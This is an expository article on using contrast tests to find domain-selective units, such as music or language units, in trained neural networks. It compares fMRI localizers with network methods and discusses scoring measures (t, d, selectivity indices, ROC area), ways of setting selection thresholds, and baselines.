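# Finding domain-specific units in trained neural networks with contrast tests

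## What a contrast test measures

A contrast test finds the parts of a trained neural network that respond more strongly to one kind of input than to another. An experimenter runs two sets of stimuli through the network, such as recordings of music in one set and of speech and everyday sounds in the other, measures the network's internal activations, and looks for components that activate more strongly for music. Neuroscientists developed the test to find brain regions used for language, face recognition or reasoning about other people. Researchers have since applied it to networks that process sound and text, and some have concluded from the results that a network contains music units, language units or units for social reasoning.

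These claims relate to an older question of whether a system with many abilities uses separate parts for separate domains or the same parts for several. A domain is a class of inputs or tasks that a study treats as one kind. A contrast test can help answer this question only in combination with other measurements, because of what the test records.

### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic. The arithmetic is arranged in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A unit is one numbered component of a layer's output, and its activation is the value it takes for a given input. For example, a violin recording might give unit 17 an activation of 5.2, and a barking dog 0.8.

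Studies differ in what they count as a unit. In *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024) examined a sound-detecting network. The network runs learned filters across a picture of each recording's energy at every frequency over time. A late layer averages the results into 256 numbers per recording, and they count each number as a unit.

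Language models offer more choices. Nearly all of them are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the standard design as a stack of layers, or blocks, with two parts each: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

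list after the block = list before the block + output of attention + output of the feed-forward network

This running sum is called the residual stream. Later papers credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual coordinates of the list as it leaves each block as its units. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) instead uses neurons, the intermediate values inside a feed-forward network.

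Whether the units are stream coordinates or neurons affects how to interpret a count of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any depth as the original input plus everything that earlier components have added. The value of coordinate 300 after block 20 is therefore its value after block 19 plus whatever block 20 added. A preference for music that arises early can persist through many blocks and be counted as a new unit after each one. Neurons do not inherit values in this way, because each layer computes its own from scratch.

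Recording activations does not change the network. In ablation, the experimenter disables chosen units, usually by fixing their activations at zero or at their average value, and measures how much worse the network performs.

### The functional localizer in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers often analyse the scans by aligning everyone's brain to a shared template and averaging across people at each location. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* that this blurs functional regions, because each region sits in a somewhat different place in different people. The problem is worst where neighbouring regions have different functions, as in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal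 lobe that textbooks associate with speech. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that one set of subregions there responds quite specifically to language and a surrounding set takes part in many kinds of task, so activity reported "in Broca's area" could come from either set.

A functional localizer defines a brain region by its response. The experimenter scans each person during a standard contrast between two conditions, marks the voxels that respond more to one than to the other, and then studies the question of interest in that person's marked voxels.

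The standard contrast for language comes from *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010). Participants read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". The team built the non-words by recombining syllables of real words and matched them to the originals in length. Both kinds of string require readers to recognise letters and assemble sounds, but only the sentences have a full set of word meanings and a structure that joins them. Subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences should therefore leave the response to meaning. Sentences may also be more interesting than non-words, so a second experiment added a memory test, which is harder for non-words and should draw more attention to them. The active areas looked much the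 same in both experiments.

The results support analyzing each person separately. No location on the template responded to the contrast in more than 18 of the 25 people. Within the regions the team chose, the patterns from the two halves of a person's scans had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.10 for patterns from different people. In all 13 regions, the difference between sentences and non-words was larger when the team defined the region separately in each person than when they used the group average.

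If the same data are used to choose a region and to measure its response, chance fluctuations that helped a voxel get chosen also inflate its measured response. This problem also arises in work on networks. To avoid it, Fedorenko and colleagues left out each person's first scanning run when they defined the regions, then measured the response in that run. They also required the contrast to hold in new participants and for both spoken and written material. Three of the 16 candidate regions failed, and three of the remaining 13 were borderline on one of the checks.

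The most common criticism of localizers is that a contrast may miss regions that matter for the function. Fedorenko and colleagues accept this, so when the marked regions don't respond during another task, they conclude only that regions for word and sentence meaning don't respond to that task. Language and the task could still share regions that the contrast missed.

### The same procedure on a network

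To run a contrast test on a network, researchers present both sets of stimuli, record every unit, compare the two sets of activations unit by unit, and keep the units with the largest differences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the brain-imaging work, and recorded the output of every block. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream, which gives 131,072 units. Keeping the top 1 percent leaves about 1,310 of them.

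A language model produces an activation for every token, so the experimenter has to reduce each text to one number per unit, a step with no counterpart in the scanner. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for their language contrast but averaged over all tokens for contrasts that targeted arithmetic and social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the activation at the last token before the model must answer a question. These methods can rank the same units differently. If a unit responds to one informative word in the middle of a story, that response counts toward the average but may not show up at the last token.

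The table illustrates what the comparison picks up, using invented average activations for three units in an audio network. The resting level is 1, and the control set contains equal numbers of speech clips and everyday sounds.

| Unit | Music | Speech | Everyday sounds | Average of the control set | Music minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
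| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Unit A responds only to music, unit B responds equally to music and speech, and unit C responds to everything. The contrast of music against the rest correctly rejects C, but it gives A and B the same result even though B does not distinguish music from speech. B passes because the everyday sounds lower its control average. Most real studies divide the difference by a measure of its uncertainty, which would lower B's score because its control responses are split between 1 and 9. With a few hundred clips, B would still score far above C.

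The result also depends on the mix of sounds in the control set. With nine everyday sounds for every speech clip, B's control average falls to 1.8 and its difference rises to 7.2, well above A's 4. Two separate contrasts would show that B doesn't distinguish music from speech. Music minus speech gives 4 for A and 0 for B, while music minus everyday sounds gives 4 for A and 8 for B.

### Three different claims

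The statement that a network "has music units" can mean at least three things. It can mean that some units have a higher average response to music than to the control set. It can mean that these units respond only to music. Or it can mean that the network relies on these units to process music and for no other purpose.

Units A and B both pass as music-preferring in a test against the pooled control set. Only A is exclusive to music among the three domains in the table, and a fourth domain, such as birdsong, might activate it too. The table doesn't show whether later layers use these units. If none uses A, removing it changes nothing, however selective it is. Unit C responds at 5 to every kind of sound, so no contrast would select it, but it may be indispensable if later layers need that steady response.

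A contrast test directly measures preference, and the evidence for a preference is good when researchers check it on new stimuli. Kim and colleagues chose their music units using one set of recordings and found that the units also responded more strongly to music in another set. AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise tested their language units on sentences and non-words that they had not used to select the units.

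Showing that units respond only to one domain requires testing them on other domains too. Neuroscientists have done this for the brain's language regions. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* describes how they identified the regions with the sentence contrast, then gave the same people arithmetic, working-memory and cognitive-control tasks. All but one of the regions showed no response to these tasks. The evidence from networks is weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that their language units respond more to natural language than to equations or computer code, which shows that the preference holds in new comparisons but not that the units are unresponsive to other domains. Kim and colleagues' music units still respond fairly strongly to other sounds, more so than the music-selective populations in human auditory cortex, so they are not exclusive to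 music.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish, because a part can respond during a task that does not need it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* gives an example from the brain. In neural networks, the evidence comes from ablation, which needs a baseline because removing almost any units does some harm. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the top 0.5 percent of units localized for grammar had an average effect of 5.34 percent on a grammar benchmark, about 5.5 times the 0.97 percent effect of ablating randomly chosen units. At the top 5 percent, the effects were 15.17 and 12.72 percent, a ratio of only about 1.2.

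Even when removing the selected units does clearly more harm than removing random units, the damage may extend beyond one domain. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can no longer perform any task posed in words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compared units from an arithmetic contrast with units from a contrast for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. Removing the arithmetic units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units on all three of the study's theory-of-mind benchmarks. The theory-of-mind contrast used only ten stories per condition, while Tsvilodub and colleagues used a much larger set and report causal evidence for units that serve theory of mind. The stimuli may therefore explain part of the failure.

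The strongest evidence that networks use different neurons for different domains comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Disabling the neurons that mattered most for one task cut accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 percent on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 percent. The researchers selected these neurons with attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron's activation affects the model's answer, rather than by a contrast in activation. Their result supports the existence of neurons that a model uses mainly for one domain, but doesn't show whether comparing activations alone would have found them.

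## Scoring how selective a unit is

Which units score highest in a contrast test depends on how the researcher summarises a unit's activations for each stimulus and scores the difference between the two sets of stimuli.

### One activation per stimulus

The sound-detecting network of Kim and colleagues sets negative values to zero (ReLU), then averages each filter's output over the clip. This average pooling discards timing. A unit that outputs 8 for one second of a ten-second clip and 0 for the rest averages 0.8, the same as a unit that outputs 0.8 throughout. Their maximums would be 8 and 0.8. Averaging therefore favours units that respond to a whole passage of music over those that respond to a cymbal crash. Silence at the end of a clip also lowers the average. When Kim and colleagues tested rearranged clips, they gave every clip eight seconds of sound and two of silence so that length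 could not explain a difference.

For text, a unit's score can use its activation at the last token or its mean activation over all tokens. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. The mean has less random variation, but it includes tokens from before the two kinds of story diverge.

Scoring units by their activation at the last token can rank them in the opposite order from scoring them by their average activation over many tokens. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.2 higher at every token of a target story than in a control story, and its random variation from token to token has a standard deviation of 1. At the last token, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging over 25 tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so the same difference becomes one standard deviation. (The gain is smaller in real text, where activations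 at different tokens don't vary independently.) Now suppose a second unit with the same random variation differs only at the last token, by 1. Its difference is one standard deviation at the last token, but averaging reduces it to 0.04, which is 0.2 standard deviations.

### Welch's t and the number of stimuli

Most contrast tests on networks use Welch's t, which divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference:

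t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here m is a unit's average activation, s is the standard deviation of its activation across stimuli, and n is the number of stimuli. The subscript 1 marks the target set and 0 marks the control set. Kim and colleagues use this formula with music as the target and call it the music-selectivity index (MSI). Jamaa and colleagues apply it to activations averaged over tokens.

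A large t means that chance in the sampling of stimuli is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the difference may still be small, because the standard error shrinks as stimuli are added. One of the two sets of recordings in the music study has 3,999 music clips and 11,010 others. If a unit has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups and its average is 0.02 higher for music, the standard error is 0.5 × √(1/3,999 + 1/11,010), or about 0.0092, so t is about 2.2. That passes the conventional threshold for significance in a single test, even though the difference is only 0.04 standard deviations. With ten stimuli per condition, the same t would require a difference of about 0.97 standard deviations, about 24 times as large.

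This makes t a poor basis for comparing studies, or even two contrasts within one study. Jamaa and colleagues used 10 stories per condition to find units for theory of mind and 100 problems per condition to find units for arithmetic. If a unit of each kind separated its conditions equally well, the arithmetic unit's t would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Kim and colleagues switch from the MSI to a response ratio when they compare networks and datasets. They explain that the MSI depends on the number of inputs.

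The number of stimuli matters less when ranking units within one contrast, because it is the same for every unit. It still affects how reliable the ranking is, since ten stories give a rough estimate of each unit's average.

Matched pairs of stimuli allow a more sensitive test, the paired t-test, which Tsvilodub and colleagues use for two of their four groups of stimuli. It compares the average difference within pairs with the spread of those differences, so variation that both members of a pair share, such as the topic of a story, cancels out. For example, with 100 pairs, a mean difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 in each set, the unpaired t is 1.4. If the activations within pairs have a correlation of 0.95, the paired t is 6.3. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares its grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as two separate sets, although they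 come in closely matched pairs, so its scores probably understate how consistently some units distinguish them.

### The standardised difference

Dividing by the spread of the activations, rather than by the standard error, removes the dependence on sample size:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d, and neuroscientists call it d-prime. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* uses it to score how strongly neurons prefer faces, with the standard deviation taken across stimuli. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses the same formula and keeps cells whose peak d is at least 0.2. Adding stimuli makes the estimate of d more precise but doesn't inflate it. When both sets contain n stimuli, t equals d × √(n/2), so d and t rank units in the same order.

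The standard deviation in the denominator depends on how varied the stimuli are. A trained network normally gives the same activation each time it receives the same clip, so all the spread comes from differences between clips. A unit that responds strongly to orchestras and weakly to solo voices will have a higher d in a study that uses only orchestral music than in one that also uses solo voices.

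A high d can also come from a very weak response. If a unit averages 0.11 for music and 0.10 for other sounds, with a standard deviation of 0.005, d is 2. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* notes this limitation and reports d-prime alongside an index based on response size, which does not account for variability.

### Ratios and the class selectivity index

The response ratio is the average activation for the target divided by the average for the control set, m₁/m₀. The class selectivity index uses the same two averages:

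index = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

For activations that are never negative, the index runs from −1, for a unit that responds only to the control set, to 1, for a unit that responds only to the target. Dividing the top and bottom by m₀ shows that a ratio of r gives an index of (r − 1)/(r + 1). Kim and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.07 for their music units, which converts to an index of about 0.35. The conversion is exact for a single unit but only approximate for a group average. For example, two units with ratios of 1 and 3 have an average ratio of 2, which converts to an index of 0.33, but their actual indices, 0 and 0.5, average 0.25.

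At the high end, the index changes much less than the ratio. When the ratio rises from 19 to 39, the index rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. Both measures are also unstable when responses are close to zero. Average responses of 0.02 and 0.001 give a ratio of 20 and an index of 0.90, even though the unit barely responds to anything. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of neurons, deals with this by excluding index values when total activity falls below a minimum.

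Negative activations cause a more basic problem. ReLU rules them out in the music network, but coordinates of a language model's residual stream can be positive or negative. With averages of 2 for the target and −1 for the control, the ratio is −2 and the index is 3, which is outside its intended range of −1 to 1. With −1 for the target and −2 for the control, the target average is higher, but the ratio is 0.5 and the index is −0.33, as if the unit responded more to the control. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* displays index values beyond 1 or −1 as 1 or −1, which makes the graph tidier but hides why the values were out of range. For its noisiest signals, the study also uses a measure that divides by the standard deviation and remains usable when an average is negative.

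A ratio of average activations is meaningful only if zero means "no response". Adding 10 to all of a unit's activations leaves t and d unchanged, but turns averages of 5 and 1 into 15 and 11 and cuts the ratio from 5 to 1.4. In a residual stream, a coordinate may stay near 10 for every input, so its distance from zero is a poor measure of its response to a particular input.

Scores that count how often a unit is positive have a related weakness. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to particular languages and records activations at two points in the network. At one point, activations in every layer of two models are positive almost exactly half the time, so their sign carries no information about the language. When neurons were selected there instead of at the other point, two sign-based scores lost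 74 to 94 percent of their selectivity, while the study's own score lost 29 to 50 percent.

### Signed and absolute activations

Researchers who use t on language models differ in how they treat negative values. Jamaa and colleagues give a formula that uses signed activations, and they select the units with the highest t. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes the absolute value of every activation before computing t, following AlKhamissi and colleagues, who describe their measure as a difference in activation magnitude. Tsvilodub and colleagues compute t from signed activations and rank units by the absolute value of t. The table applies the three procedures to invented units whose activations stay close to the averages shown.

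| Unit | Target | Control | Highest signed t | Highest t on magnitudes | Highest absolute t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 1 | selected | selected | selected |
| H | −3 | −1 | rejected | selected | selected |
| J | −1 | −3 | selected | rejected | selected |
| K | 2 | −2 | selected | rejected | selected |
| L | 1 | 3 | rejected | rejected | selected |

Later layers can multiply a coordinate by a negative weight as easily as by a positive one, so −3 may carry as much information as 3. This is a reason to compare magnitudes, and by that measure unit H responds strongly to the target. But comparing magnitudes misses unit K, whose sign alone separates the two conditions perfectly. Ranking by absolute t finds every unit that distinguishes the conditions, including L, which responds more to the control, so only some of the selected units prefer the target.

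When activations are averaged over tokens, the result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. A unit that alternates between 4 and −4 averages 0 if the signs are kept and 4 if absolute values are taken first.

The treatment of signs may also explain a result that surprised Jamaa and colleagues. They compared their top units with a "bottom" group, which they describe as the least involved in the task, and found that disabling the bottom group did more damage on a mathematics benchmark. They define the bottom group as the units with the lowest t. On a signed scale, those units have the strongest preference for the control stimuli, here easy arithmetic problems, so they could well matter for mathematics. Tsvilodub and colleagues draw their comparison group from units with an absolute t close to zero, which is a better test of the effect of removing units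 with little preference for either set of stimuli.

### The unit as a detector

A difference between averages doesn't show how well a unit separates individual stimuli. One way to test that is to label a clip as music whenever the unit's response exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of music clips labeled music, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other clips labeled music. Precision is the share of clips labeled music that are music.

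A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen music clip produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen control clip, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the unit separates the clips no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If the activations in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.04 gives an area of 0.51, a d of 0.97 gives 0.75, and a d of 2 gives 0.92.

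Kim and colleagues report this probability as their effect size. In a network trained without music, the average response across all units was stronger for music than for other sounds (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁷⁶). The probability was 0.689, so the non-music clip produced the stronger response in about three of every ten pairs.

The next table compares all the measures on three invented units, each tested on 1,000 music clips and 1,000 control clips. Units D and F have bell-shaped activations, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 1 respectively. Unit E's activation is close to 1 for every control clip and for 90 percent of the music clips, but is 50 for the other 10 percent.

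| Unit | Music | Control | Response ratio | Class selectivity index | d | t | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 45 | 0.92 |
| E | 5.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 10.5 | 0.55 |
| F | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 45 | 0.92 |

Unit E has the largest difference in averages and by far the highest ratio, but it is the worst detector. At a threshold of 10, its precision is 100 percent but its recall is only 10 percent. It may be a good detector of something narrower, such as bagpipes. D and F are equally good detectors, although F's difference in averages is 200 times D's.

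Precision also depends on how common the target is. For unit F, a threshold of 4 gives a recall of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. In a collection with 3,999 music clips and 11,010 others, about 66 percent of the clips above the threshold are music. If only one clip in a thousand is music, precision drops to about 0.5 percent with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

### Comparisons of the measures

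Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* how far these measures diverge on real units. They recorded how AlexNet, an image-classifying network, responded to 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of the images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues approximated this test using each unit's top 60 images and compared it with several other measures.

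One unit in the first fully connected layer scored as highly selective for monarch butterflies but was a poor detector of them. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most, and its class selectivity index was 0.92, meaning its mean activation was 24 times as high for monarchs as for other classes. However, those 59 images were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximises informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The unit reached 0.82, but more than 99 percent of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

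Gale and colleagues call that last figure, 99 percent, a false-alarm rate. In the usual sense of the term, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than 18 percent, because the unit's informedness is 0.82. The 99 percent figure is so high largely because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. In a set with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, roughly 85 percent or more of the images above the threshold would be monarchs. The unit is therefore quite good at telling a monarch from a random alternative, though it is useless for finding monarchs in a large collection.

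The evidence against the class selectivity index is stronger. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined scored above 0.9. Yet across all the layers they tested, no unit responded to more than 8 percent of a category's images more strongly than to every image from other categories. The index is high partly because many units are at zero for most images, which keeps the average for other categories low, and partly because each unit is scored on whichever of 1,000 categories has the highest average. The second reason does not apply to a two-way contrast between music and other sounds, where the category is fixed.

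In a more recent comparison, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*) ran two checks on each of 18 measures of how well a description such as "music" fits a unit. One check removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the description too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

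Adding labels nearly always lowered the raw difference between averages, but removing labels lowered it for only about 60 percent of units. Suppose 1 percent of clips are music and a unit's activation is 1 for music and 0 for everything else. Removing half the labels leaves the average of the labelled clips at 1 and raises the average of the rest to only 0.005. The difference barely changes, but the correlation between activation and label falls from 1 to about 0.7. The study computes the ROC area in two directions, and it failed one of the two checks in each. Correlation passed both checks, as did four other measures, including one version of the area under the precision-recall curve.

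Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare labels. When a label applied to more than 10 percent of the inputs, nearly every measure passed the check for overly broad descriptions. The problem is less severe for most contrast tests because they use equal or moderately unequal sets. It returns when someone finds a unit with balanced sets and then describes what the unit does in ordinary recordings or text.

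In a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked how reliably each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for the raw difference between averages. Units that training assigns to one category are easier cases than most units a contrast test examines. The result still offers some support for current practice, because ranking units by their correlation with the label on a fixed set of stimuli gives the same order as ranking them by a t-statistic that assumes equal spread. Welch's t equals that statistic when the two sets are the same size.

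The choice of score can also change a study's conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English and disabled them to measure the effect. When the study ranked units by activation multiplied by the gradient, an estimate of each unit's influence on the model's output, the Chinese units were significantly selective in all 17 models and the English units in only five. When it ranked units by activation size in nine models, the units for each language were significantly selective in seven, so the apparent advantage for Chinese depended on the ranking.

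### Matching the measure to the question

The t statistic is the right measure for testing whether a unit has any preference, provided that the researcher corrects for the number of units tested. It also works for ranking units within one contrast. Comparing selectivity between studies, networks or contrasts requires d or the ROC area, because neither grows with the number of stimuli. The response ratio and the class selectivity index describe how much stronger a response is, but they are useful only when activations cannot be negative and the averages are well above zero.

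To claim that a unit detects music, a study needs to report recall and precision at a stated threshold and the proportion of music in the test set. If it also publishes each unit's averages, standard deviations and numbers of stimuli, readers can calculate t, d and both ratio measures. The detector measures require the activation for every stimulus, because averages alone don't show how much units such as E and F differ as detectors.

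## Deciding which units count as selective

Scores rank units, but a claim about music units or language units also needs a cutoff for which units count. Researchers set this cutoff in two main ways. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring units. A significance threshold keeps every unit whose score would be unlikely if its average response were the same in the conditions being compared.

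### Keeping the top 1 percent

AlKhamissi and colleagues use top-k selection. In a model with 131,072 recorded units, they keep the 1,310 with the highest t-values. They chose a fixed size partly to compare models. This also makes it easy to draw random sets of the same size for ablation.

The rule returns 1,310 units whatever the network contains. Suppose that no unit distinguishes sentences from non-words. The t values still differ from unit to unit, because each comes from a limited sample of stimuli, and some of them have to be the highest. A one-sided p-value is the probability that a unit with no preference would reach a t at least as high as the one observed. By definition, 1 percent of units with no preference have a p-value below 0.01, which is about 1,310 of 131,072. Nearly all the selected units would therefore look significant at that level if nobody corrected for the number of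 tests. With 240 stimuli per set, their t values would run from about 2.3 to 4.4. (Activations are correlated across units, so the number below 0.01 would vary a lot from one set of stimuli to another, but it would still average about 1,310.)

With 240 stimuli per set, a t of 2.3 corresponds to a standardised difference, d, of only 0.21, so a reader who saw d might suspect a weak effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues used ten stimuli per condition for theory of mind. With sets that small, even the lowest-ranked of these spurious units would have a d of about 1.1, so the reader would not have that warning. They kept the top 1 percent for that contrast too, and disabling those units had different effects in different models.

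Top-k selection can also leave out units that belong in the set. If 20,000 units really respond more strongly to sentences, selecting the top 1 percent omits about 18,700 of them. The size of the set therefore doesn't measure how much of the network responds to a domain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that disabling just the top 0.125 percent, or 164 units in a model of this size, clearly lowered scores on language benchmarks, so there is no reason to treat 1 percent as a natural boundary.

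### Correcting a threshold for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 131,072 units, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which requires a t of about 5. This keeps the probability of selecting even one unit by mistake at or below 5 percent, but it misses many units with a weaker preference.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistaken selections among all the units selected. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the units from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each one a limit that depends on its rank:

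limit = q × rank / number of units

Here q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, often 0.05. The researcher finds the last unit in the list whose p-value is at or below its limit, then keeps that unit and every unit ranked above it. The table shows the procedure applied to ten invented units.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
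| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 | no | no |

The procedure keeps four units. It keeps the unit at rank 3, even though that unit's p-value exceeds the limit for its rank, because the p-value at rank 4 is within its limit. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would keep five units, and Bonferroni's correction would keep two.

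If the procedure keeps 1,310 of 131,072 units, each has a p-value of at most 0.0005, and on average no more than about 65 of them should be mistakes. If no unit is selective, the procedure keeps none about 95 percent of the time. These guarantees assume that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation, and tests on units in a residual stream may not meet that condition.

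In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) used this rule on a language model they had trained to give neighbouring units on a grid similar responses. They presented 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words and kept every unit with a corrected p-value below 0.05. Before testing, they blurred the activations across neighbouring units to imitate fMRI, so each test covers a small patch of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues also compute corrected p-values, but only to describe how selectivity varies with depth in the network, not to choose their language units.

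A corrected threshold can select no units at all, whereas top-k selection always selects k. But the number of units that pass the threshold depends on the number of stimuli. At a cut-off of p = 0.0005, a unit needs an effect size (d) of about 1.75 to pass with ten stimuli per set, but only 0.15 with 1,000. A study with many stimuli may therefore report a large "language network" made up mostly of units with only a slight preference for language. Requiring a minimum d as well as a significant p-value would prevent this.

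Tsvilodub and colleagues combine the two rules. They keep the units that are significant after correction, but if these make up more than 1 percent of the model, they keep only the top 1 percent. They also try a stricter score for contrasts with several target and control conditions. They compare every target condition with every control condition and score each unit by its lowest t-value, so one weak comparison is enough to exclude it. When they used this score with two of their stimulus collections combined, often fewer than 1 percent of units were significant, so a rule that always kept the top 1 percent would have included units that failed the test.

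### Baselines for the selected set

A baseline repeats the analysis under conditions where the effect should be absent. In the most general version, the experimenter shuffles the "music" and "other" labels across the clips, recomputes every unit's score, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If 400 units on average exceed a threshold with shuffled labels and 4,000 exceed it with the real ones, up to about 10 percent of the 4,000 probably exceed it by chance. Shuffling preserves the correlations between units, so it requires no assumption about them.

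In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues built a similar baseline for 67 grammatical phenomena. They took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected the top 1 percent of units separately in two halves of the relabelled sentences. The two sets shared 1.03 percent of their units. The paper gives the chance level as 0.01 percent of all units in the model, which equals 1 percent of the selected set, so the baseline overlap was almost exactly at chance. This rules out that the procedure keeps selecting the same units merely because their activations are unusually large or variable.

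A shuffled-label test cannot detect a confound, meaning a property other than the domain that differs between the two sets. If the music clips are louder than the others, shuffling spreads the loud clips across both sets. A unit that responds to loudness then scores low with shuffled labels and high with the real ones, just as a music unit would.

A substitute contrast can detect some of these cases. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in their grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd but left the grammar intact. This contrast also selected 13.33 percent of the units selected for agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb. Different kinds of agreement shared between 15 and 23 percent of their units. They conclude that the agreement units mainly track grammar. But the overlap with odd meanings is more than ten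 times the chance level, so some of those units probably respond to unexpected words in general.

An untrained network gives a baseline for the claim that training produced the units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to social situations. The 2025 paper reproduces this kind of mistake in BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at an uncorrected p below 0.05. According to the paper, none of these correlations would be expected to survive a correction.

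In the same paper, a classifier trained on the random model's activations predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this result, because positive and negative reviews use different words, and a random network still turns different words into different activations. For the same reason, a contrast test on an untrained network can find units with a real and repeatable preference that was not learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one of the same design as well as with chance.

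It also lists more specific baselines, such as resetting a single block, using a partly trained model, and applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation mixes all the coordinates together without losing information. If a contrast test finds as many selective coordinates after the rotation as before it, the original units have no special role in representing the domain.

Han and colleagues used GPT-2, a weak trained model released in 2019, for a similar purpose. GPT-2 performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. Their method separated its neurons for language from its neurons for everything else, but only in the larger models did it also separate neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning from each other. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks are unlikely to explain this finer separation, since GPT-2 can represent the words too.

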